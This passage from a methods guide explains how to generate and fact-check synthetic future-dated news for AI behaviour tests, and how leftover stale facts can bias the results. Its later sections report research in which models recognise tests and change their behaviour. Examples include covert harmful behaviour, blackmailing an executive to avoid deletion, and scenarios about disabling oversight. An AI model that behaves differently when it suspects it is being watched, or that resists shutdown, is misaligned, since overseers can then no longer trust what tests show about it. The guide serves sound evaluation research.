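| Claude Opus 8, Anthropic's newest model | Invented | January 2029 | Named as current |
| Dana Whitlock, acting under secretary of commerce | Invented | Since 26 February 2029 | Named, new in the post |
| Tessaly Compute, a data-centre company | Invented | Founded in 2027 | Explained at first mention |
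| Public comments on Tessaly's plan for Marion, Ohio | Invented | 1 February to 30 March 2029 | Still open |
| Hearing on the plan | Invented | 14 March 2029 | Upcoming until 13 March, past from 15 March |

One of the articles might begin like this:

> COLUMBUS, Ohio, 15 March 2029 – State regulators heard nine hours of testimony on Wednesday about the data centre that Tessaly Compute plans to build in Marion. Dana Whitlock, who became acting under secretary of commerce last month, said the new administration had not taken a position. Residents have until 30 March to comment.

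The article does not mention the election, the inauguration or the Olympics, but they affect what it says. Whitlock is new and serving in an acting role because the administration is less than eight weeks old. The article also includes Tessaly Compute, a company that did not exist in 2026, which is a small sign that time has passed.

The generator has added the nine hours of testimony, so the tester should enter that detail in the record before the generator writes the next article. Otherwise, the generator may write in a report dated 20 March that the hearing had six hours of testimony. Writing the articles in date order makes this easier. NeoQA's entries work the same way. The entry for Selvia Renek ends with a dated history of eight events, from her praise for a dessert in March 2024 to her blog post about a certification scheme that August.

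Zheng and colleagues had a model compare each paragraph of their articles with the list of established facts and with the rest of the article. The model rewrote any paragraph that conflicted with either, then added the paragraph's new facts to the list. It rewrote 30.89% of the paragraphs, even though the prompt for the articles had forbidden exact details from outside the list. That prompt also banned quotations and required a bracketed placeholder for any name not on the list. A tester would have to relax both rules, because news without quotations, or with brackets in place of names, would look artificial.

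Rules about order help keep the dates in the record consistent. *SynthCorp* (2026), a system that invents company data for testing AI agents, links its events with relations such as "precedes", "within" and "overlaps". In the record above, the founding of Tessaly must precede the comment period, the hearing must fall within the comment period, and the inauguration must precede Whitlock's appointment. If the tester moves the hearing to April, the comment period must change too under the second rule.

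### How long the articles remain usable

Invented articles about the future go out of date as real events diverge from them, and a model trained later may have those events in its training data. If an article dated March 2029 mentions that a well-known company replaced its chief executive in mid-2027, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot check this, but a model with a training cutoff in 2028 probably can.

The same happens to real names that the tester carried forward, such as the name of a minister who resigns in February 2027. An article that names an invented president becomes useless for any model trained after the 2028 election, but one that refers only to "the president" remains usable.

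A tester can keep a scenario usable for longer by dating its invented changes shortly before the scenario date. If Whitlock's invented appointment as acting under secretary is dated early 2029 instead of 2027, a model needs training data from early 2029 to show that it never happened. But if every change falls in the last two months, nothing changes in 2027 or 2028, and the world looks static again. Fictional small companies are useful for these middle years, because their absence from a model's training data would not be very surprising.

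Amalvy and Huang forecast facts from 1 January 2026 onward, but their paper is dated 20 January, so the forecasts had begun to go out of date before it was published. By December 2026, nearly all of the scenario year has passed, and the training data of models with a June cutoff may include what really happened in the first half. Anyone can still run the method for a later year, preferably with a more recent database.

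Zheng and colleagues designed their dataset so that they can change its dates. For example, they can move a fictional hurricane from August 2030 to September 2043. They can also shuffle places, winners and costs within realistic limits to produce new events. Moving a date is simple for a hurricane but harder for the 2034 World Cup, which has a real host and real players who would be nine years older in 2043. In the record for March 2029, a tester could easily move the hearing in Ohio by a year, but would also have to change the age of the new administration.

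Publishing the articles can also limit their use, because a later model may learn them in training, perhaps along with the fact that they are synthetic. Glockner and colleagues released their dataset in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. Zheng and colleagues label their events as fictional, which protects readers but could also help a future model recognize the events as fictional. A tester who wants to reuse a set of articles has reason to keep it private and to compare the record with the news before each new round of tests.

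## Checking drafts with software and with human fact-checkers

A generator given a good fact sheet can still depart from it or add a name from its training data, so the tester has to check the drafts. Software can do most of the comparing, and people can check the claims it cannot settle. Nobody appears to have measured how well such a review works on synthetic future news, so the available figures are indirect evidence from related tasks, such as checking news summaries or finding errors in research papers.

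### The order of the review

1. Extract every claim whose truth depends on the date, such as who holds a post, which product is newest or how many members an organisation has.
2. Sort the claims by kind: roles, products, scheduled events, changing numbers and invented events.
3. Compare the roles with a database that records start and end dates.
4. Check the other real-world claims by search, and the invented ones against the record of the invented world.
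5. Send the doubtful claims to a person, along with a random sample of whole articles, including some in which the software found nothing.
6. Correct the errors and run the checks again, because a correction can create a new contradiction.

The draft below is invented. Its date is also the day of writing.

> BRUSSELS, 4 December 2026 – NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg told European broadcasters on Friday that the alliance's 30 members would share warnings about AI-generated news. The European Broadcasting Union will discuss the plan at its News Assembly in Larnaca. Engineers showed a detector built on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's latest Opus model.

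| Claim | Kind | Where to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoltenberg heads NATO | Role | Database | Wrong: he left in October 2024 |
| NATO has 30 members | Changing number | Search | Wrong: Sweden became the 32nd in 2024 |
| The News Assembly is still to come | Scheduled event | Fact sheet | Wrong: the EBU scheduled it for 19–20 November |
| Claude Opus 5 is the latest Opus model | Product | Anthropic's model list | Wrong: Opus 5.5 has replaced it |
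| NATO's head spoke to broadcasters on Friday | Invented event | Record of the invented world | Acceptable, with the right speaker |

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models report political news, requires an extracted claim to make sense by itself, be specific enough to check, contain only one assertion and keep the meaning of the original. The one-assertion limit matters most for outdated facts. The first sentence of the draft combines an invented speech with a real office and a real number, and a checker that judges the whole sentence may accept it because most of it is fine. Splitting a text into claims and judging each one is an established method, used by older tools such as FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024).

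Models are good at splitting text into sentences that make sense by themselves. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 split news summaries this way, and a person judged 204 of the 206 sentences accurate. This figure does not count claims the model left out, so it is safer to extract too many claims and filter them afterwards, as Wilde and colleagues do.

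### Comparing roles with a database

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that prefer an outdated answer although they can recall the newer one, describes how to get dated roles from Wikidata. For each post, a query returns every holder with a start date (property P580) and an end date (property P582), and software sorts the holders by start date. A name is right on date *d* if

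start date ≤ *d* < end date

For example, Friedrich Merz succeeded Olaf Scholz as Chancellor of Germany on 6 May 2025, so a draft dated 28 May 2025 that names Scholz as chancellor fails this test.

The test works only if somebody has entered the end date. If Scholz's were missing and the software treated his term as still running, both names would pass. *IA-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions about dated events, instructs its model to assume that an officeholder remains in post unless the model finds an explicit end. For checking drafts, it is safer to flag any holder who has a successor in the list, even without an end date. The flag doesn't prove an error, because some posts, such as co-chair, have two holders at once.

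Some entries have no dates. According to *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026), an undated statement may be true for as long as its subject exists, like the number of floors in the Eiffel Tower, or only at present, like the thickness of a glacier. A role without dates therefore needs a search. So does a role that may have passed to someone else in the past few weeks, because volunteers may not have updated the entry.

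### Why a model's memory is not enough

The easiest check is to have the generator review its own draft. It can correct slips such as a wrong tense, but not facts that changed after its training data ended. If a minister resigned in August 2026 and the training data ended that April, the generator relies on the same outdated name when it writes and when it reviews. The earlier experiments showed that its confidence is also of little help in finding these errors.

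Self-review can fail even when the model has learned the new fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and then on changed answers. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was right, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. The training text never stated that the old answer had stopped being true, and news reports often omit this too.

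Davidson and colleagues used weekly music charts to test GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 and found a weaker form of the effect. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same rank the week before or after.

This is a reason to check roles by asking "Who is NATO's secretary general on 4 December 2026?" and comparing the answer with the draft, rather than asking whether the draft is right. But open questions are harder in other respects. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right one only about half the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

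Telling a model to verify a text can also make its answers worse. In *FutureBench*, GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly under the basic prompt, whether the accompanying passage was true or false. When the prompt told it to verify the passage, on 186 of those questions it both repeated the planted error when given the false passage and declined to answer when given the true one.

A separate checking model with outdated training data can flag correct facts as errors. If a draft correctly names a new minister, the checker may flag the name because its training data includes only the predecessor. A tester who then changes the name to the predecessor's puts a stale fact into the article.

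*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts on claims from before 2024 with their verdicts on claims from 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 70.07 to 48.74, and its share of "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%. On another measure, its verdicts on the later claims were no better than guessing. These scores do not distinguish between rejecting true claims and accepting false ones.

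*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its test set includes true claims about events of 2024 and 2025. The researchers kept only claims that a model had misjudged when it had no documents to consult, so the set shows that such errors occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Checking the rest by search

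Search removes much of this weakness. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, took 431 news stories from March 2024 and had GPT-4o insert believable errors into a copy of each. Several models, including GPT-4o, then rated how plausible each version was. Without search, GPT-4o's AUROC for telling real from altered stories was 0.585, close to chance. It rose to 0.824 when the model could search an archive of 811,000 articles, and to 0.931 with Google. These models are old, but the comparison suggests that the quality of the search matters too.

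In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, web search corrected 52.56% of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts and 60.07% of Moonshot-V1's. The researchers gave the models search only for claims the models had already misjudged, so the experiment does not measure how often search turns a right verdict into a wrong one.

Software that searches for wording similar to a claim may overlook a sentence whose dates refute the claim, and report that there is not enough information. *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (2024) gives the example of a claim that the Italian politician Matteo Renzi was a full-time student in Singapore in 2006. Searching for what the person was doing at the time works better than searching for the claim itself.

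A checker should also count several copies of one story as a single confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes such a case, in which newspapers of the same group carried one agency story.

An unsupported claim may still be true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that answer financial questions, first looked for each claim in the documents a system had used and then searched elsewhere. Treating every claim missing from those documents as invented would have made between 43% and 91% of the flags false alarms. The invented events in synthetic news have no support anywhere, so a checker that searches the web for them will flag them all. It needs to compare them with the record instead.

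Wilde and colleagues tell their checkers when a text was written and reserve "false" for clear contradictions. They count ambiguous claims as true, which is reasonable for scoring a chatbot. For checking a draft, a third label, "unsettled", is more useful because a person can then review those claims.

### How well automated checkers perform

Judging whether a document supports a claim is the best-studied part of the task. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checking system on 29,320 claims and reported a balanced accuracy of 79.51%, level with the best published checkers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

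A checker that is right 80% of the time produces many false alarms when most claims are correct. Suppose 500 articles contain 4,000 claims, 5% of them wrong, and the checker is equally accurate on correct and wrong claims. It catches 160 of the 200 errors but also flags 760 of the 3,800 correct claims. Only about one flag in six is a real error, so flagged claims should get a second search before a person reviews them.

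Simple facts may be easier to check. In the study of AI browsers, GPT-5.5 compared 880 sentences from news summaries with the source articles and labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable; 94% of its labels matched human ones. *CAAFC* (2026), a fact-checker that takes the order of events into account, reports almost complete agreement between models and the majority of three human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the comparison used labels on which the models were unanimous, which probably favoured easy cases.

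Finding every error in a long text is harder than judging claims one at a time. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker for research papers found 60% of 90 planted mistakes overall and 56% of the planted mistakes in running text. People confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 problems it flagged in real papers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so a tester who runs a second check should use a different model. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught the most errors also tended to make the most comments.

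A tester can measure a checker in the same way, by putting old facts into copies of correct drafts and counting how many the checker finds. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models, so the planted facts should include minor posts, and some of the errors should be deletions.

### What human fact-checkers catch

People check short items well when they can search. Chen and colleagues used Google to check 100 of the real and altered news stories without seeing the labels, and they were right on 99%. They were experienced researchers working on their own dataset, so hired reviewers may do worse.

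In *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026), experts with doctoral-level training who worked without help correctly judged only 60.8% of checkable claims in long AI-written research reports. In later rounds, an AI checker that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and an expert decided the dispute. After four rounds, accuracy had reached 90.9%. For doubtful claims, a reviewer should therefore see the claim, the software's objection and the source it found. Reviewers should see the random sample without flags, since its purpose is to find what the software missed.

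Fluent text can also mislead professionals. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. The AI introduced four of the six major errors in the scripts, and the journalists did not catch those four. One journalist kept the odd phrase "training railings" and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The study was very small, and most of the errors concerned style or length.

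*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a fact-checking system with external tools agreed with the reference judgments on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It also cites earlier work in which an assertive tone affected how many errors people noticed, and news is usually written assertively.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the browser study, two people gave the same label to 87% of 269 sentences, a kappa of 0.67. Written rules can help. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, agreement among experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

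We found no published measurement of how long it takes to check an article. The hours spent on ParallelEvents are a poor guide because they covered building as well as checking. If a reviewer has a finished fact sheet and needs one minute per claim, an article with ten claims takes ten minutes. A claim that needs a new search may take five minutes.

### A checklist that includes omissions

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC published along with their study of chatbots, lists 38 types of error. Some, such as broken links and refusals to answer, do not apply to synthetic articles. The table presents four of the others as questions for a reviewer.

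| Error type | Example from the toolkit | Question about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date statement | Copilot gave NATO 30 members, based on an article from 2023 | Was this true once, and is it still true on the article's date? |
| Wrong chronology | In June 2025, Copilot wrote that astronauts were due back in February 2025, though they had already returned | Do the tenses and the order of events fit the date? |
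| Wrong relations | Perplexity counted Vladimir Putin's four years as prime minister as part of his presidency | Do the people, posts and organisations belong together? |
| Fabricated fact | ChatGPT limited England's bird flu measures to certain regions | Does an invented detail contradict a real fact or the record? |

One mistake can belong to several types. A tester who wants to count errors should give each one a main type.

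The toolkit also lists the omission of significant details, which needs a separate procedure because an omitted detail leaves no sentence to extract. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. From one paper, he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

A good way for a reviewer to find omissions is to list the developments the article should mention before reading the draft, using its subject, its date and the fact sheet. For a White House report from March 2029, the list would include the new administration. The reviewer then looks for each item and, since no article mentions everything, decides whether its absence would surprise an informed reader.

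Some omissions are visible only when the articles are read together. A reviewer should also list the companies, people and disputes in all the articles and count how many are new since the tested model's cutoff. If none are new, the set depicts a world that has not changed since the cutoff, even if each article passes review on its own.

### Headlines and full articles

A headline usually contains one to three checkable facts, while each news summary in the browser study had about ten sentences to check. If 2% of facts are wrong and the errors are independent, about 4% of headlines with two facts contain an error, compared with about 18% of articles with ten facts.

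Short texts are also easier to review. In LiveFact, Xu and colleagues put every AI-written claim of one or two sentences through at least three rounds of review, and more than 90% passed. They attribute this partly to strict prompts and partly to the ease of the task. One rejected claim, which nobody could verify, was that the UN secretary-general paused for exactly 12 seconds in a meeting.

Checking 150 headlines with two facts each takes five hours at one minute per fact, and checking 150 articles with ten facts each takes 25 hours. Headlines are therefore the better choice if the test only has to suggest that time has passed, but they still need the check across the whole set.

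### Estimating the errors that remain

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B has found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all errors, B's 30 errors are 60% of the total:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

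Together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so an estimated four remain.

The formula assumes that B is as likely to find an error A missed as one A found. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the articles also contain ten outdated facts that neither reviewer recognises, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty fact sheet. Their lists don't change, so the formula still gives 50, but the true total is 60 and 14 errors remain.

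Two AI models are especially likely to get the same facts wrong. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock market prices, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

The estimate can also be too high. If A checks mainly names and B mainly dates, their lists overlap little and the formula gives a large total. False alarms also raise the estimate, so a third person should remove them before the calculation.

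A random sample gives a different kind of estimate. Suppose a reviewer reads 150 randomly chosen articles after correction and finds no error. If a share *p* of all articles contained errors, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2%

A common shortcut is 3/*n*, here 3/150. One article with an error in the sample would raise the bound to about 3%.

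The bound covers only errors that the reviewer can recognise. If the reviewer notices the problem in only 60% of faulty articles, a clean sample is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3.3% (2% / 0.6). The sample must also be random, because articles that the software has flagged, or the first 150 that the generator wrote, may differ from the rest.

### When human review is worth its cost

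Automated checks cost little. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper, although the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50. The most expensive model in LiveFact needed $9.27 to judge 4,392 claims at three dates each, or less than a tenth of a cent per verdict, not counting the collection of evidence. The reviewer's time is therefore the main expense, and a few rules help to direct it:

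- Always check the fact sheet and the record of the invented world by hand. One wrong row can recur in hundreds of articles.
- Have a person decide every doubtful claim that the tested model might recognise as wrong. These include prominent posts, changes before its effective cutoff, and anything that follows from the calendar.
- Replace doubtful names in minor posts with a description such as "a ministry official". This is quicker than researching them.
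- Read every article in a small set. Thirty articles at ten minutes each take five hours.
- Use a random sample for a large set. If several errors have the same cause, correct the cause, generate the affected articles again and draw a new sample.
- Discard an article if replacing it is cheaper than repairing it, but check that this does not remove a whole subject from the set.

Other researchers can judge the review only if the tester publishes enough detail about it:

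- the dates of the database copy and the searches
- the checking model, its cutoff, its prompt and the share of planted errors it caught
- the number of reviewers, their experience, the sources they could use and the time they spent per article
- the errors by type, with each reviewer's count before discussion and the overlap
- the size of the random sample, the method of drawing it, the errors in it and the resulting upper bound
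- the known errors left in the articles and the number of articles discarded

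## Finding out whether the remaining errors change the test result

Even a careful review leaves some errors in the articles. They matter only if they change what the tested model does. A visible anachronism can do this by making the model treat an article as invented, and the resulting bias depends on how the model behaves in that case.

### Bias in both directions

Suppose a test measures how often a model takes some undesired action, with and without future news in its prompt. Let *E* be the true date effect, the change in that rate in percentage points when the model believes the news. Let *d* be the share of articles the model disbelieves, and *S* the change in the rate when it disbelieves one. Then

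measured effect = (1 − *d*) × *E* + *d* × *S*

The numbers below are illustrative and assume that the model disbelieves 30% of the articles.

| True date effect | Behaviour when the model disbelieves an article | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | As usual, as if there were no article | 7 points |
| None | Undesired actions rise by 20 points | 6 points |
| 10 points | Undesired actions fall by 20 points | 1 point |
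| 10 points | The same as when it believes the article | 10 points |

A test can therefore understate a real date effect, almost hide it, or show one that doesn't exist. Disbelief doesn't distort the result if the model still acts exactly as it would on real news, but a tester can't assume this.

There is no simple correction. Dividing the measured 7 points by 0.7 gives the true 10 only if the articles the model disbelieves don't affect its behaviour. Dropping those articles creates a new bias, because the model may be most likely to disbelieve articles that report large changes, and those may also affect it most when it believes them.

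Research on evaluation awareness gives little basis for guessing which way the errors would change the result. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests). When Anthropic suppressed one internal representation of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately.

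Google's Gemini does not fit this pattern. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, researchers ran it in three sets of artificial scenarios, including one in which it could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and noted what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in. Gemini acted unethically less often than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation. The researchers say they have no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour.

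The same stale fact can affect models differently. One model might treat a 2029 article that names the wrong president as a trap, while another might treat it as fiction, so the tester has to measure the effect on the model being tested.

### Evidence that models notice artificial scenarios

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from the MATS research programme supervised by Marius Hobbhahn, compared models' judgments with people's. Three researchers rated how realistic 198 prompts and transcripts looked. The researchers also asked the models questions such as whether a conversation was a test, using 162 wordings, and averaged the answers.

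The report's summary gives a correlation of 0.8 between the models' ratings and the human ones. In the detailed results, the correlations for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about 0.8 for transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and about 0.6 for chats. The human raters agreed with each other less, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.67 for agents and 0.38 to 0.60 for chats. This can happen because the models' ratings were compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's. Still, the disagreement among raters means the human standard was itself uncertain.

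The researchers also found that multiple-choice options, ethical dilemmas and placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" made scenarios seem artificial to the models. They did not report outdated facts among these features, and their material was not dated news. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, a later study by MATS and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that models tend to overestimate the likelihood that they are being tested.

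Repairing an unrealistic scenario is difficult. In another project, researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate the probability that scenarios designed to reveal whether a model would disable its own oversight were tests. The estimates ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. The researchers combined several ways of making the scenarios more realistic and rewrote the text twice, but the estimates only fell to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the researchers' own everyday prompts, they were mostly between 0.10 and 0.35. The main cue was the conflict between the model's goals and its instructions, and the scenarios could not work without it.

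The same could happen in a test with future news. If the task already looks like a test, correcting the articles or planting errors in them may make no measurable difference. The tester should therefore first run the task without any news and check how often the model's reasoning mentions a test.

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show that this concern applies to recent models.

- Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so, according to a passage that Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes from its system card.
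- For Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of internal activations found that the model considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. This figure comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary.
- In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, with apparently modest effects on behaviour.
- Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card.
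- Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, as Anthropic reports.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

None of these results isolates stale facts as the cue, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that does. The nearest example is a single case from 2024, described by Nadeau in *AI pulls back the curtain*, in which testers hid a sentence about the best pizza toppings in hundreds of pages of essays. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence and wrote, without being asked, that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or to test its attention. The sentence was irrelevant to the essays rather than outdated, but the case shows that one odd factual statement in a long text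 can be enough for a model to mention a possible test.

### True news that models reject

Models sometimes disbelieve accurate news, so a model's disbelief of a synthetic article may not be caused by the errors in it. Gemini 3 disbelieved real articles from 2025 when Karpathy showed them to it. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his complaint that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024.

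Some cases in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* are closer to a test with future news. In February 2026, the user asked Gemini about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. In its reasoning, Gemini called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that somebody was testing how it handled information about the future. It took the date in its prompt as further evidence. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional, although both existed.

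An older version made a related mistake, according to a user's report titled *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*. While reviewing a document that cited sources from January and March 2025, the model correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but still suggested that the document took "a future perspective" and that its author should describe events from those months as possibilities.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* measured how often models doubt true news. The researchers took 195 sets of five short news passages, most of them genuine reports from the two weeks before a chosen date in 2026. They showed a model each passage separately, with that date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The models had no knowledge of the period. When asked about 20 events from 2026 without any documents, they answered "unknown" every time.

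| Model | Invented passages it called fabricated | Genuine passages it called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

When nobody asked, the same models questioned the invented event in only 4–6% of the written explanations of their forecasts. Doubt may be more common in a test of behaviour, because forecasting tasks are set up for models to use the news. By the earlier calculation, if news that a model disbelieves has no effect on its behaviour, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 9.5 points with 5% disbelief and as 5.4 points with 46%.

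### Four groups of articles

A tester can separate the effect of stale facts from these other causes by running the same task with four groups of articles. The dates in the table are for a test of Claude Opus 5.5 prepared in December 2026. The model's stated cutoff is June 2026.

| Group | Articles | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Old news | Real, from before the tested model's cutoff | September to November 2025 |
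| Recent news | Real, from after the cutoff | September to November 2026 |
| Checked articles | Synthetic, after the full review | September to November 2026 |
| Altered articles | The same synthetic articles with planted stale facts | September to November 2026 |

Using the same months in both years keeps seasonal subjects similar. The groups should also match in topic, length and layout, and the date in the prompt should fit the articles. Each comparison then tests something different.

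| Comparison | What differs | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Old and recent news | The date and the events | The model reacts to later news, by believing it or by doubting it |
| Recent news and checked articles | Who wrote the text and whether the events happened | Synthetic articles are a poor substitute for real ones |
| Checked and altered articles | Only the planted facts | Stale facts change the model's behaviour |

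The comparison between checked and altered articles best isolates the effect of the errors because each pair differs in only a few words. For example, the tester could replace the German chancellor's name with "Olaf Scholz", a former chancellor, or "Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest model" with "Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model". Both replacements were already out of date by the tested model's cutoff, so it can recognise the errors.

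A useful extra check is to plant errors that the model cannot recognise because they concern changes after its training cutoff, such as calling Claude Opus 5 the newest model. If these errors have the same effect as the ones it can recognise, the cause is something other than recognising a stale fact, such as awkward wording introduced by the edit.

Suppose the model takes the undesired action in 10% of runs with old news, 16% with recent news, 15% with checked articles and 10% with altered ones. Stale facts would then have hidden a real date effect. If the rates were instead 10%, 10%, 10% and 16%, in the same order, stale facts would have produced a false date effect.

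Real news is also an imperfect standard. If the model behaves the same with old and recent news, the date may have no effect, or the model may not have believed the recent news. The tester needs a separate measure of whether the model believed the news to tell which explanation is right.

The comparison also can't extend past the day of writing, because there is no real news from 2029 yet. If checked articles from autumn 2026 work as well as real ones, that is some reason to trust articles dated 2029 that come from the same generator and go through the same review. A tester can add the 2029 articles as a fifth group, but a model may be less likely to accept a gap of three years than a gap of five months.

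### From planted errors to the remaining ones

Every altered article contains an error, but only a few of the checked ones do, so the tester estimates the distortion in the real test by multiplying the effect of the planted errors by the share of checked articles that still contain a visible error. If planted errors shift behaviour by 6 points and 2% of the checked articles contain an error, the distortion is about 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 points. This assumes that the remaining errors resemble the planted ones.

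The share of faulty prompts also limits how much the errors can change the result. If 2% of prompts contain errors, the overall rate can't change by more than two points, even if the errors reverse the model's behavior in every one of those prompts. So when each prompt contains a single article and the review found few errors, a date effect of 10 points is too large for the errors to explain, and no further experiment is needed.

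Prompts with several articles are more likely to contain an error. If each prompt has ten articles and 2% of articles contain errors, independently of one another, about 18% of prompts contain at least one faulty article. If one faulty article has the same effect among ten as it does alone, the distortion rises to about 1.1 points. The four groups are most useful when prompts contain several articles, when the date effect is small, or when an older test used articles that nobody checked.

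### How many articles the comparison needs

To detect a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Power is the chance of finding a difference if it exists. To detect a difference between 16% and 10%, the formula gives about 490 articles per group, or 1,960 across all four groups. For 13% and 10%, it gives about 1,770 per group, because halving the difference makes the required number almost four times as large. A tester who makes all three comparisons and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% needs about 650 articles per group to detect the 6-point difference.

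These numbers assume that each result comes from a different article. Running 49 articles ten times each also produces 490 results, but results from the same article tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 490 results contain about as much information as 490 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 175 independent ones.

Pairing each altered article with its unaltered version can reduce the sample size needed. Suppose the planted facts cause the undesired action in 8% of pairs and prevent it in 2%, which again gives a difference of 6 percentage points. About 220 pairs would then be enough to detect it. Pairing doesn't help if chance variation between runs is so large that the two results in a pair are unrelated.

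The review takes most of the effort. At the rates assumed earlier, checking 490 articles takes about 82 hours and checking 490 headlines about 16. The altered versions need little extra checking, since only the planted facts differ.

A non-significant difference does not rule out an effect. If each group has 490 articles and a rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.8 to +3.8 percentage points. The tester should report that interval instead of writing that stale facts had no effect.

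### Asking the model whether an article is real

Users rarely ask a model whether a news article is genuine or whether a conversation is a test, so asking these questions to measure the model's belief gives it a reason to become suspicious. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* warns that direct questions may make models seem more aware of tests than they are in normal use. The gap between 46% and 4–6% in *One Fabrication Is Enough* is consistent with this, although the first figure is for genuine passages and the second for invented ones.

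The wording of the question also affects the model's answer. A commenter on the MATS report tried two of its questions on records of Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. When asked whether the purpose was to help a user or to test the AI, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 randomly chosen prompts real in all three attempts. A question that described the asker as an auditor looking for synthetic conversations produced many more false alarms.

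A tester can limit these problems in several ways.

- Ask in a separate run, so that the question cannot affect the behaviour that the test measures.
- Ask about all four groups in the same words and compare the answers. If the model calls 46% of recent news, 60% of checked articles and 75% of altered ones invented, the 15 points between the last two are the best estimate of what the planted facts add.
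- Use several wordings. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to list an article's verifiable claims, judge only those, and give a credibility score from 0 to 1. This directs attention to facts and away from style.
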